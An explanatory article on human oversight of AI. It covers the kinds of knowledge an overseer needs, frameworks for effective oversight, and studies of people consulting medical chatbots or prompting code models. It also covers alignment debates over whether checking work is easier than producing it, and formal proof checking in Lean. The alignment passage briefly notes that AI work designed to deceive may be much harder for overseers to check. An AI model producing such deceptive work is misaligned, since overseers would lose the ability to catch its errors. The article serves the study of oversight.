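# How much domain expertise people need to oversee AI systems

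## What an overseer does and what an overseer can know

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means supervising an AI system to notice and correct its failures. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions about individual people, and they often count on an overseer, such as a doctor, loan officer or caseworker, to catch the system's mistakes. Some overseers have domain expertise, which is trained knowledge of the subject the AI is working on, such as radiology or statistics. Others know a good deal about AI but little about the subject. How much an overseer needs each kind of knowledge depends on the part of the job.

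*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks computed tomography (CT) scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score for haemorrhage. A radiologist or an emergency doctor then reads the scan with those marks in view and decides what to do. The patient may be treated late or not at all if the tool misses a bleed, or may undergo an unnecessary procedure if it marks something harmless.

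### Three tasks

Someone first has to put a question to the system. The CT tool needs no written question, so the person only has to choose which scans to send and remember that the tool checks only for bleeding, so an unmarked scan may still show a fracture or a tumour. Asking takes much more work with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which takes instructions in ordinary language. A doctor who describes the same patient to a chatbot has to choose what to mention, such as last night's fall, the blood-thinning tablets and the headache that began a week earlier. If the doctor leaves out the tablets, the chatbot will not have that information.

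The next step is assessing. Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for monitoring an AI system: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must detect them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly. For the radiologist, the score has to appear on the screen in time, and she has to notice that a highlighted patch is in an odd position and understand what that implies. Good interface design helps a lot with the first two preconditions. Clear standards and explanatory tools can help with the third, but much of it depends on what the overseer already knows.

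Some interventions require more knowledge than others, so an overseer can know enough to stop a system but not enough to replace its answer. In the CT case, a clinical lead with authority and a reason for suspicion can suspend the tool for certain conditions and notify the vendor. A radiologist who overrides the tool and corrects the report must reach the right diagnosis without the tool's help.

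### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose the tool highlights a bright patch near the middle of the brain and gives it a high score. Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan, but so do harmless calcium deposits. A radiologist uses domain expertise to tell them apart by shape, position and the patient's history. The same expertise lets the radiologist find what the tool left unmarked, such as a thin layer of weeks-old blood that has faded to nearly the shade of the brain beside it.

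AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to use them. It has no shared definition, which the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists among the field's main challenges. The OECD published a framework for schools in June 2026 that covers understanding how AI systems function, evaluating their outputs critically and using them responsibly, according to Digital Watch's *OECD publishes AI literacy framework for schools*. Prompting skill, the ability to word instructions so that a system gives better output, is one part of AI literacy. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise treats literacy as something that improves prompts but also includes evaluating the output. For the radiologist, AI literacy means knowing that a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean the tool is right nine times in ten, that a tool may do badly on scans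 unlike its training examples, and that a chatbot can give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

The third kind is knowledge of the particular system and its record of errors. Someone with AI literacy would know that the CT tool probably has weak spots, but only experience with this tool, or a log of its past mistakes, can show that it tends (say) to mark calcium as blood in older patients. This knowledge can become outdated because a vendor can replace the model without changing what the user sees on screen. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in tests of how well people work with AI. It requires a new estimate of what the AI can do alone on every test item whenever the model changes.

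Having one of these doesn't mean having the others. The ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) found that domain experts who were helping to design criteria for judging an AI system often struggled with AI concepts, and so had trouble understanding the task itself. Conversely, someone who thoroughly understands AI's weaknesses but has no medical training knows that any patch the tool marks might be a false positive, but can't tell whether the bright patch is one. Peh and colleagues distinguish knowing that language models hallucinate, or fluently invent false statements, from catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure. Their proposed test of AI skill deliberately excludes job knowledge by giving candidates every fact the work needs. This isolates skill with AI well, but overseers at work seldom receive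 all the facts they need to check an answer.

Specialists can also lack the third kind. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy regulator, describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Some of its recommendations were unsafe or wrong, with particular concern over rare cancers and atypical patients that its training had not adequately covered. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. According to the EDPS, many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of how the system worked to challenge it confidently. The case shows that a provider cannot assume a specialist's training will make up for not knowing the system's weaknesses. It does not separate that problem from the others, since a rushed doctor may also miss errors in a familiar system.

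It is less clear how the kinds of knowledge combine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) notes that domain knowledge and AI literacy might compensate for each other, or strengthen or even weaken each other's effects, depending on the task, and that there has been little research on this. One person doesn't need to have all three kinds. In the CT case, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a gradual change in how well the tool performs), which works only if they talk to each other.

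### Two accounts of effective oversight

Knowledge is only part of what makes oversight work, and two recent accounts give it different roles. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh write about agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as code or a browser. They name four components of oversight, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory.

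- **Knowledge** is an adequate understanding of the system: its outputs, capabilities, limits, controls and ways of failing.
- **Observation** means seeing and interpreting what the system does, including its intermediate steps.
- **Control** means directing the system, for example by limiting which data it may reach or which actions it may take without approval.
- **Intervention** means stepping in, in time, to pause, redirect, correct or shut down.

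The fourth, intervention, depends on the other three. A pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh find that the builders of the agents they observed tend to provide intervention and some control but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did.

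Subject knowledge is not on this list. By "knowledge", Passi and Singh mostly mean knowledge of the system, which is close to the second and third kinds above. They treat domain expertise, AI literacy and familiarity with the task as separate traits that affect what a user needs to see. Yet when the work is specialised, nearly everything on the list requires subject knowledge. Observation includes interpretation, and an agent's intermediate steps mean little to a person who does not know how the work should go. Steering, their term for control before a run, corresponds to asking and requires the user to foresee where the work could go wrong. Intervention requires the user to identify the fault and fix it. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations that deploy agents in high-stakes settings to identify what domain expertise is needed to judge whether the work follows an acceptable method.

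The other account starts from the purpose of oversight, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects; a broken stop button gives the overseer none. Epistemic access is knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions are those suited to the role, above all the intention to reduce risk. By their definition, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

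Sterz and colleagues map helpful and harmful factors onto these four conditions, and they connect domain expertise with two of them. Expertise mainly improves epistemic access, because a physician with long experience of a disease is more likely to know when a system has diagnosed it wrongly. It can sometimes add causal power too. In the CT case, a hospital clerk with the right login could delete the tool's finding, but only a doctor could replace it with a sound diagnosis. Expertise has no similar link to self-control or fitting intentions. A brilliant radiologist may lack self-control at the end of a night shift, and may lose fitting intentions in a department that rewards speed above all. Training for the oversight role is the only factor that Sterz and colleagues connect with all four conditions. Their mapping is an argument about how these factors usually work and isn't based on measurements.

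They also decline to make competence a fifth condition, because they take it to consist largely of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. They deliberately leave the word "sufficient" open and set no general threshold. An overseer may be ignorant of some aspects of a situation and still know enough for the task, so on this account people without deep subject knowledge can be effective overseers wherever the risks are simple enough to recognise.

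The accounts agree that a person who has the power to intervene but no basis for judging when to do so is an overseer in name only. They differ over the overseer's state of mind. Sterz and colleagues include attention and motive in the definition, while Passi and Singh put more weight on what builders and employers provide, including time, authority and readable records.

### Errors in both directions

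An overseer can fail by trusting an AI system too much or too little. Over-reliance means following wrong advice. For example, a radiologist might send a patient home because the tool reported no bleeding, even though the scan shows a bleed. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the tool correctly marks a small bleed and the radiologist dismisses it as calcium.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might glance at a "no bleed" result and sign the report although the patient's symptoms point to a haemorrhage. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system usually works well, because it is then reasonable to pay attention to other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists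 call learned carelessness.

Careful people can also over-rely on a tool. A junior doctor may study the scan for ten minutes, fail to recognise the faint bleed and accept the tool's wrong answer. Telling this doctor to be more vigilant will not help much, but teaching them what old blood looks like might. The radiologist who only glanced at the scan already had that knowledge. The EDPS describes an intermediate case, in which people who feel unqualified to challenge a system on specialised material defer to its apparent expertise.

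Two numbers describe how well an overseer checks AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. Both come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling real signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Peh and colleagues insist on measuring the two rates together. In an invented example that shows why, the CT tool reports on 100 scans and gets 10 of them wrong.

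| Overseer | Wrong reports flagged (of 10) | Correct reports flagged (of 90) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Wary reader | 8 | 27 | 80% | 30% |
| Sparing reader | 6 | 9 | 60% | 10% |

On catch rate alone, the overseer who rejects everything comes out best, without having looked at a single scan. To separate skill from mere suspicion, Peh and colleagues use a standard measure called sensitivity:

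d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A d′ of zero means the overseer flags right and wrong reports at the same rate. The wary reader scores about 1.37 and the sparing reader about 1.53, so the sparing reader is slightly better at telling right reports from wrong ones despite catching fewer errors. A hospital might still prefer the wary reader, because a missed bleed can kill and a needless second look takes a few minutes.

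A second measure, the criterion, describes how readily an overseer flags a report as wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes can lead an overseer to flag more reports, which raises the rates of both caught errors and false alarms. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, an overseer has to get better at telling wrong reports from right ones.

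## How subject knowledge changes what people ask

An overseer can check an answer carefully and still miss the problem if the question left out a decisive fact. Doctors have long known how much a diagnosis depends on the information they gather first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's own account agreed with the one they finally accepted. A doctor draws out that account by asking questions, but people who consult a language model have to do much of that work themselves.

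### From a vague worry to a usable question

Hua and colleagues wrote a script for a patient who first types that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. Over three more messages, the patient mentions thirst, tiredness, a "sugar problem", a skipped shot, a sore belly, strange breathing and, finally, a plan to go to sleep. Together these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can follow missed insulin. A doctor asking a chatbot about the same patient would ask differently from the start.

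The person asking has to decide which facts matter. This patient knows about the diabetes and the skipped injection but doesn't connect either with the vomiting, and so leaves both out of the first message. A doctor would put both in the opening line.

People also have to name their problem, and the wrong name can mislead the model. "Maybe food poisoning" is a diagnosis that points the model towards fluids, rest and dry toast. In another of the scripts, a person with a possible blood clot writes that they may have pulled a leg muscle, and all three models that Hua and colleagues tested responded with advice for a muscle strain. Other people's opinions about the problem can mislead a model too. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. When family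 or friends in the case played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases rose nearly twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

Constraints are the conditions an acceptable answer has to meet. A doctor treating a patient on blood-thinning tablets would ask for pain relief that is safe to take with them. A layperson asking about the same patient might only ask what to take for a headache, and get an answer that would suit most people but could be unsafe for this patient.

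Finally, someone has to notice that a reply isn't good enough and know what to ask next. A doctor who reads advice about a pulled muscle can see that it doesn't rule out a blood clot, and will ask about swelling, recent travel and hormonal contraception. The same advice looks complete to the person with the sore leg, so they don't ask anything else.

### What members of the public got from chatbots

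*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measures the effects of these failures in the most detail. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each everyday medical scenarios to act out. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and four other doctors had listed the conditions relevant to each. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

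Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Each group produced 600 responses. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history so that participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios straight to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

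| Model | Model given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario and in about 69% of conversations with users. The rate fell by roughly 26 percentage points when users did the asking, and by more than 34 further points when they chose a final answer from the models' suggestions.

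Participants did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. On average, a conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Asking better questions wouldn't have been enough to fix this poor selection.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to find out what went wrong in the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

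The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on a single term that had little to do with the case ("Saudi Arabia" in one of them). In two other conversations, the model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. So the 26 points measure a breakdown between user and model, and poor questions can't account for all of them.

In one pair of transcripts, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. To a doctor, the two messages are quite different, because a sudden, severe headache is the classic sign of a bleed around the brain, though Bean and colleagues present them as very similar. One pair is too few to tell how much of the difference in advice came from that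 detail and how much from random variation in the model's output. Either way, it would have been safer for GPT-4o to ask the other participant how the headache began.

Participants without a chatbot were better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The groups didn't differ reliably in choosing what to do, and about 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing. Bean and colleagues didn't test why the control group did better at naming conditions. One possible reason is that a web page about headaches lists the warning signs, including those a reader might not think to mention to a chatbot.

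The experiment had no group of doctors using the same chatbots, so it doesn't measure the value of expertise directly. If the full scenario is treated as a well-posed question, the 26 points are about the most that better questions could have recovered. The comparison is imperfect, because the models handled the irrelevant details well, and a layperson who typed in everything might have done nearly as well as one who picked out the right facts. A sick person at home, though, has no written scenario to copy. Participants were also acting out illnesses they didn't have, but real users leave things out too. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, examines cases in which users gave incomplete context.

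### Beginners asking for code

Success is easier to measure in programming, because generated code either passes its tests or fails them. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a few examples of what a short program should produce and described the program in English. An early OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, then turned the description into code. If the code failed, the student could revise the prompt or give up.

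In one task the program had to total a grocery bill. A student correctly told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add up the results and apply the sales tax. The code still failed some tests because the expected totals had two decimal places and the student hadn't mentioned rounding. The student added a sentence about it, and the next version passed.

For each problem, experienced programming teachers listed the "clues" of this kind that a prompt should contain, usually three to six. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

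Many students and teachers had blamed vocabulary instead, so Lucchetti and colleagues tested its effect. They replaced technical terms in the prompts with other words that students use, and replaced students' words with the technical terms. They then gave the edited prompts to two newer models, both versions of Llama 3.1. Correcting students' terms did not reliably improve the results. A few wrong words made the results worse, such as "set" for a list or "print" for returning a value, because those words mean something else in programming.

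The students' revisions show how the follow-up step can go wrong. Some students kept changing a prompt but returned to a failure they had already seen. They eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students who didn't get stuck in such a loop. In most loops, students only reworded the prompt, although 90% of loops involved a missing clue. Of the 44 attempts that broke out, 33 did so by adding a clue or adding detail to an existing one. The students could see that the answer was wrong but didn't know what the prompt was missing.

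Writing a complete prompt takes programming knowledge, but it also takes a sense of what the model will fill in unprompted. Lucchetti and colleagues point out that a student may understand the task fully and still misjudge what the model will fill in, a skill closer to AI literacy. The comparison of 86% with 40% is also a correlation, since stronger students may have written prompts that were both more complete and better in other ways. The students wrote their prompts in early 2023, and a current model might well round a grocery bill without being told to. The percentages therefore apply to models of that period, but the main reason for the failures, which was missing content far more than clumsy wording, is less tied to one model.

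### Chatbots that ask questions back

If users don't know what to mention, the model could ask them. Researchers have tried this with newer systems than the three that Bean and colleagues used, which have all been superseded. These later studies differ in design from the original experiment, so none of them directly measures how far the gap has closed.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to one of five versions of a Google chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as consumer chatbots generally do. The other four interviewed the user, two by working through the standard topics of a medical history and two by choosing their own questions. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the chatbot's top five included the condition that the participant reported hearing from a clinician.

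The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Those that followed the standard topics scored 77.5% and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The interviewing versions' higher accuracy is good evidence that a system can supply some of the expertise the user lacks, at least for taking a medical history, where doctors worked out long ago what to ask. But only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. In the Oxford-led experiment by Bean and colleagues, most of the correct answers were lost at that last stage, when people drew their own conclusions.

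Users also have to notice an AI's clarifying questions and answer them. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, compared plain Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version they had tuned to seek context. The tuned version asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies and the plain one in 8.0%. The 130 participants in the main comparison rated the tuned version more helpful and better fitted to their situation, but had no clear preference about which they would use in future. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction and didn't check whether the answers were medically right.

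In their earlier interviews, one prototype placed its questions inconsistently within long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Another participant took them for rhetorical questions to think about alone. The researchers eventually solved this by putting the answer in a separate column, so that the questions appeared on their own in the conversation.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without special tuning, on four scripts, including those about vomiting and leg pain. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, though many of those replies also asked some. When the patient began with "chest hurt", all three models instead opened with emergency warning signs and asked questions. This suggests that the risk is greatest when a serious problem sounds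 harmless.

A short general instruction to ask before advising cut the 9 to 0, but it didn't make the models ask the right thing. Hua and colleagues ran the vomiting case again with a simulated patient, itself a language model, who revealed only what the tested model asked about. The patient revealed the diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. The script then disclosed the skipped insulin anyway, and every model recognised the danger. In the leg-pain case, by contrast, the patient revealed the long car journey in all six runs.

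These are only a few conversations, and simulated patients are a poor guide to real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated users' scores also didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. But the vomiting case shows that a model can have the medical knowledge and ask several questions without asking the one that matters.

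Newer models also still benefit from better input. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* reports that both systems generally did better on patients with low back pain when they had structured clinical information than when they had only the main complaint. Overall, the evidence suggests that the part of the gap caused by poor asking narrows when designers build a system to interview its users, but that mid-2026 models still showed it by default. How much of the loss in choosing remains is unknown.

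### Is subject knowledge the main prompting skill?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that the most important skill in prompting is expertise in the subject. His example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a recently discovered counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In short messages, Tao picks the useful idea out of a long reply, says when a result looks more complicated than he had hoped, and proposes other approaches. He almost never takes the model's advice about where to go next. Someone who copied Tao's style without knowing the mathematics would not know which result should look simpler.

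Goedecke reports the same from programming, but says that familiarity with a particular codebase helps more than a deep general understanding of software, because it lets the programmer ask whether the codebase already does what the model's suggested code would add. On this account, the knowledge that improves a prompt can be specific to one codebase or workplace. For example, a consultant new to a hospital might ask worse questions about its patient records than a clerk who has worked there for years.

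Expert wording may also change the kind of answer people get. Goedecke finds ChatGPT's replies to Tao much more concise than its replies to amateurs, and Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that responses from its model Claude tend to match the education level of the user's input. That match doesn't show that experts get correct answers more often.

*Are you a jack of all GenAI?* (Grimberg, Mason and colleagues, 2025) also supports this view. It reports interviews with scientists, designers, teachers, lawyers and others whom their fields regard as expert AI users. In nearly all the interviews, they said that writing prompts and checking the output both require knowledge relevant to the task. They also pointed to AI literacy, clear communication and critical thinking. Because the interviewees were experts describing their own success, with no novices for comparison, the study can't show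 that subject knowledge matters more than these other skills. Goedecke admits that the view is suspiciously comforting for anyone with expertise to sell.

Critics of Goedecke's essay raised the harder objection that OpenAI obtained new mathematical results with prompts that showed no great expertise. Goedecke replies that OpenAI had expert mathematicians to check and filter the output. Goedecke is therefore defending the need for expertise in assessing answers, while more or less conceding that asking takes no great expertise, at least for problems that somebody has already stated precisely. An open conjecture comes with its facts and constraints written down, much like the full scenarios that Bean and colleagues gave to the models.

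Much of the disagreement depends on what the user fails to supply. The vomiting patient knows about the insulin and would mention it if a chatbot asked the right questions. The student with the grocery bill could likewise have answered a question about decimal places. Tao contributed a judgement about which line of argument looked promising, and a clarifying question can't draw that out of someone who has never formed one. Overseers often face both situations in a single case. A chatbot might prompt a junior doctor to mention the blood-thinning tablets, but the doctor still has to realise that the chatbot's explanation of the headache doesn't fit the scan.

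## Which errors can be found without subject knowledge

Anyone can see that a link in a chatbot's medical answer leads to a missing page, but it takes medical training to see that the answer's explanation of a headache doesn't fit the scan. If an organisation knows which errors any careful reader can find, it can save its specialists for the others.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a finished grid is trivial. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, rely heavily on this difference. If checking work is easier than producing it, people can hand difficult work to an AI system and stay in control by judging the results.

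Paul Christiano thinks the idea holds in almost every field of research and development. Jan Leike defended it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. His examples include football, where spectators can tell who is winning, and smartphones, which are much easier to compare than to build. He also cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where he estimates that a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write. Four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

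The NeurIPS reviewers are machine-learning researchers themselves, so the example shows that checking a paper takes less time than producing one, not that it takes less knowledge. Agreement between two committees is also weak evidence of accuracy. They would often agree by chance because the conference rejects most papers, and both can miss the same mistake. Leike also gives the example of nutritional supplements, whose buyers are closer to the position of an overseer without subject knowledge. Without laboratory equipment, they can't tell whether a pill contains what its label lists, and the market is full of poor products.

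John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the principle comes from a biased selection of problems. Computer scientists use the name NP for a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most believe that some of these problems are slow to solve. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that this makes checking easier than solving only among problems that are easy to check. The post's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can do this with a single line that prints "hello", but no general method can determine for every program whether it halts.

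The first reply to the post argues that a customer can refuse anything too hard to judge. If a programmer delivers a program that may or may not halt, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. A later comment adds that confirming a specific security fault in code is usually easy, even when finding it was hard. Leike makes the same argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a second model points to a possible bug, a programmer can check that spot far more easily than search the whole code base. Oversight by AI critics depends on this. Another commenter objects that confirming and fixing bugs one by one never establishes that none remain.

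Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), applies more directly to people without subject knowledge. It argues that most things in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be, in ways their owners never noticed, because buyers don't know what to pay attention to. Research papers pose a similar problem. A reader of a paper about inflammation after skull surgery can look for signs of clumsily invented data, but may be unable to tell from the paper whether its result is right. One reply was that a buyer has limited time and needs only a fridge worth having, even if a long investigation would reveal flaws.

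Christiano and Leike are right about tasks that come with a test the checker can apply, and about cases where someone has already pointed to the suspected fault. They are also right that catching only some errors can be well worth the effort. Wentworth is right about tasks in which the checker has to establish that nothing is wrong, or doesn't know where to look. Overseers who don't know the subject will usually have trouble knowing where to look. Leike concedes that work designed to deceive may also be much harder to check than honest work.

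### Five kinds of error in one report

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system whether a new discharge checklist has reduced readmissions (returns to hospital within 30 days). The system analyses the hospital's records and produces a report with code, references and a conclusion. The hospital and its figures are invented, but each error below could occur in a real report.

Anyone with some patience can find some failures without medical knowledge. The manager runs the code and it stops with an error message. One reference gives a journal, a volume and a page, but the journal's website has a different article there.

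Finding mismatches between a claim and its source takes closer reading. The report cites a trial as evidence that checklists reduce readmissions, but the manager opens the trial and finds that checklists reduced missed appointments and made no clear difference to readmissions. Careful reading is usually enough, though a little knowledge can prevent false alarms. If readmissions fell from 10% to 7% in a trial, it is correct to call this a 30% reduction, because three is 30% of ten, but a manager who expected to see "3%" might flag it as an error.

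A report can rest on a wrong assumption or method even if every calculation in it is right. The system finds that 7.2% of patients who went through the checklist came back, compared with 13.2% of those who didn't, and concludes that the checklist works. But the nurses had often skipped the checklist with frail patients, who are more likely to return anyway.

| Patients | Returned, with checklist | Returned, without checklist |
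|---|---|---|
| Frail | 18 of 100 (18%) | 108 of 600 (18%) |
| Not frail | 54 of 900 (6%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| All | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 132 of 1,000 (13.2%) |

The checklist made no difference in either group. The manager sees only the bottom row, which is accurate. A ward nurse might have caught the error by knowing which patients missed out, and a statistician might have caught it by asking how patients ended up in each column.

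Omissions are even harder to see. If the system had allowed for frailty but left out deaths, a rise in deaths could look like an improvement, because a patient who dies at home can't return to hospital. People who work with readmission figures would look for a line about deaths, but the report would look complete to the manager, as the muscle-strain advice did to the person with the sore leg.

Finally, the manager may have posed the question badly. It counts every return within 30 days as a failure, including scheduled returns by cancer patients for their next round of chemotherapy. Even a correct answer could be of little help in judging whether patients are going home too soon. Comparing the answer with the question would not expose this problem, because the two match.

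The manager can find the broken code by comparing it with its result, and the misreported trial by comparing the report's sentence with its source. With a wrong method, an omission or a bad question, the report doesn't contain what the checker would need to compare it with. General AI literacy is little help with these errors, because the checker needs a working idea of who returns to hospital and why, and therefore of what a sound analysis would include.

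Novices can sometimes find omissions by using a checklist written by a specialist. For example, if a checklist for hospital readmission studies includes patient deaths, a novice can see that a study doesn't report them. The novice still won't find an omission that the specialist didn't foresee.

### Looking up what one doesn't know

Searching the web did not let skilled non-experts match experts on *GPQA*, a test published by Rein, Hou and colleagues in 2023. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% not counting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. The non-experts, many with advanced training in another science, scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing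 among the four options would give 25%.

The non-experts only had to recognise the right answer among three wrong ones, which is close to what an overseer does when an AI system offers a confident answer. Rein and colleagues rewarded question writers for questions that experts could answer and outsiders couldn't, which partly explains the size of the gap between the two groups. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how outsiders do on everyday work. But it does show that on some hard questions, people with general ability, time and a search engine do far worse than people with training.

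GPQA is no longer a good measure of the limits of AI. GPT-4 scored 39% in the original study. The best models passed the experts' score in 2024, and by the end of 2025 they were scoring above 90% on a 198-question subset called Diamond. When an outsider checks a current model's answers to such questions, the model is usually better at them than the experts were.

### When a computer checks the reasoning

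Machines can take over more of the checking in mathematics than in any other field. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a program that does this checking. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

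Formalising an argument in Lean can help someone with much less training find a gap that would normally take an expert to find. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a long paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same total) can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer thought the paper almost certainly contained a subtle mistake but declined to search for it, and advised Fukui to formalise the argument in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean and left most of the typing to AI coding agents. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that formalising the last step meant stating separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over, and Fukui could then see that the manuscript didn't prove it. This is one person's account, and Fukui already knew the manuscript well, but the omission went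 unnoticed until every step had to be formalised.

Lean can't determine whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right, but it uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and spotting the error requires knowing both Lean and some mathematics.

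This slip would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any proof of the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that a basic version of it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. A committee of five specialists reviewed the work. Their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), described their task as checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

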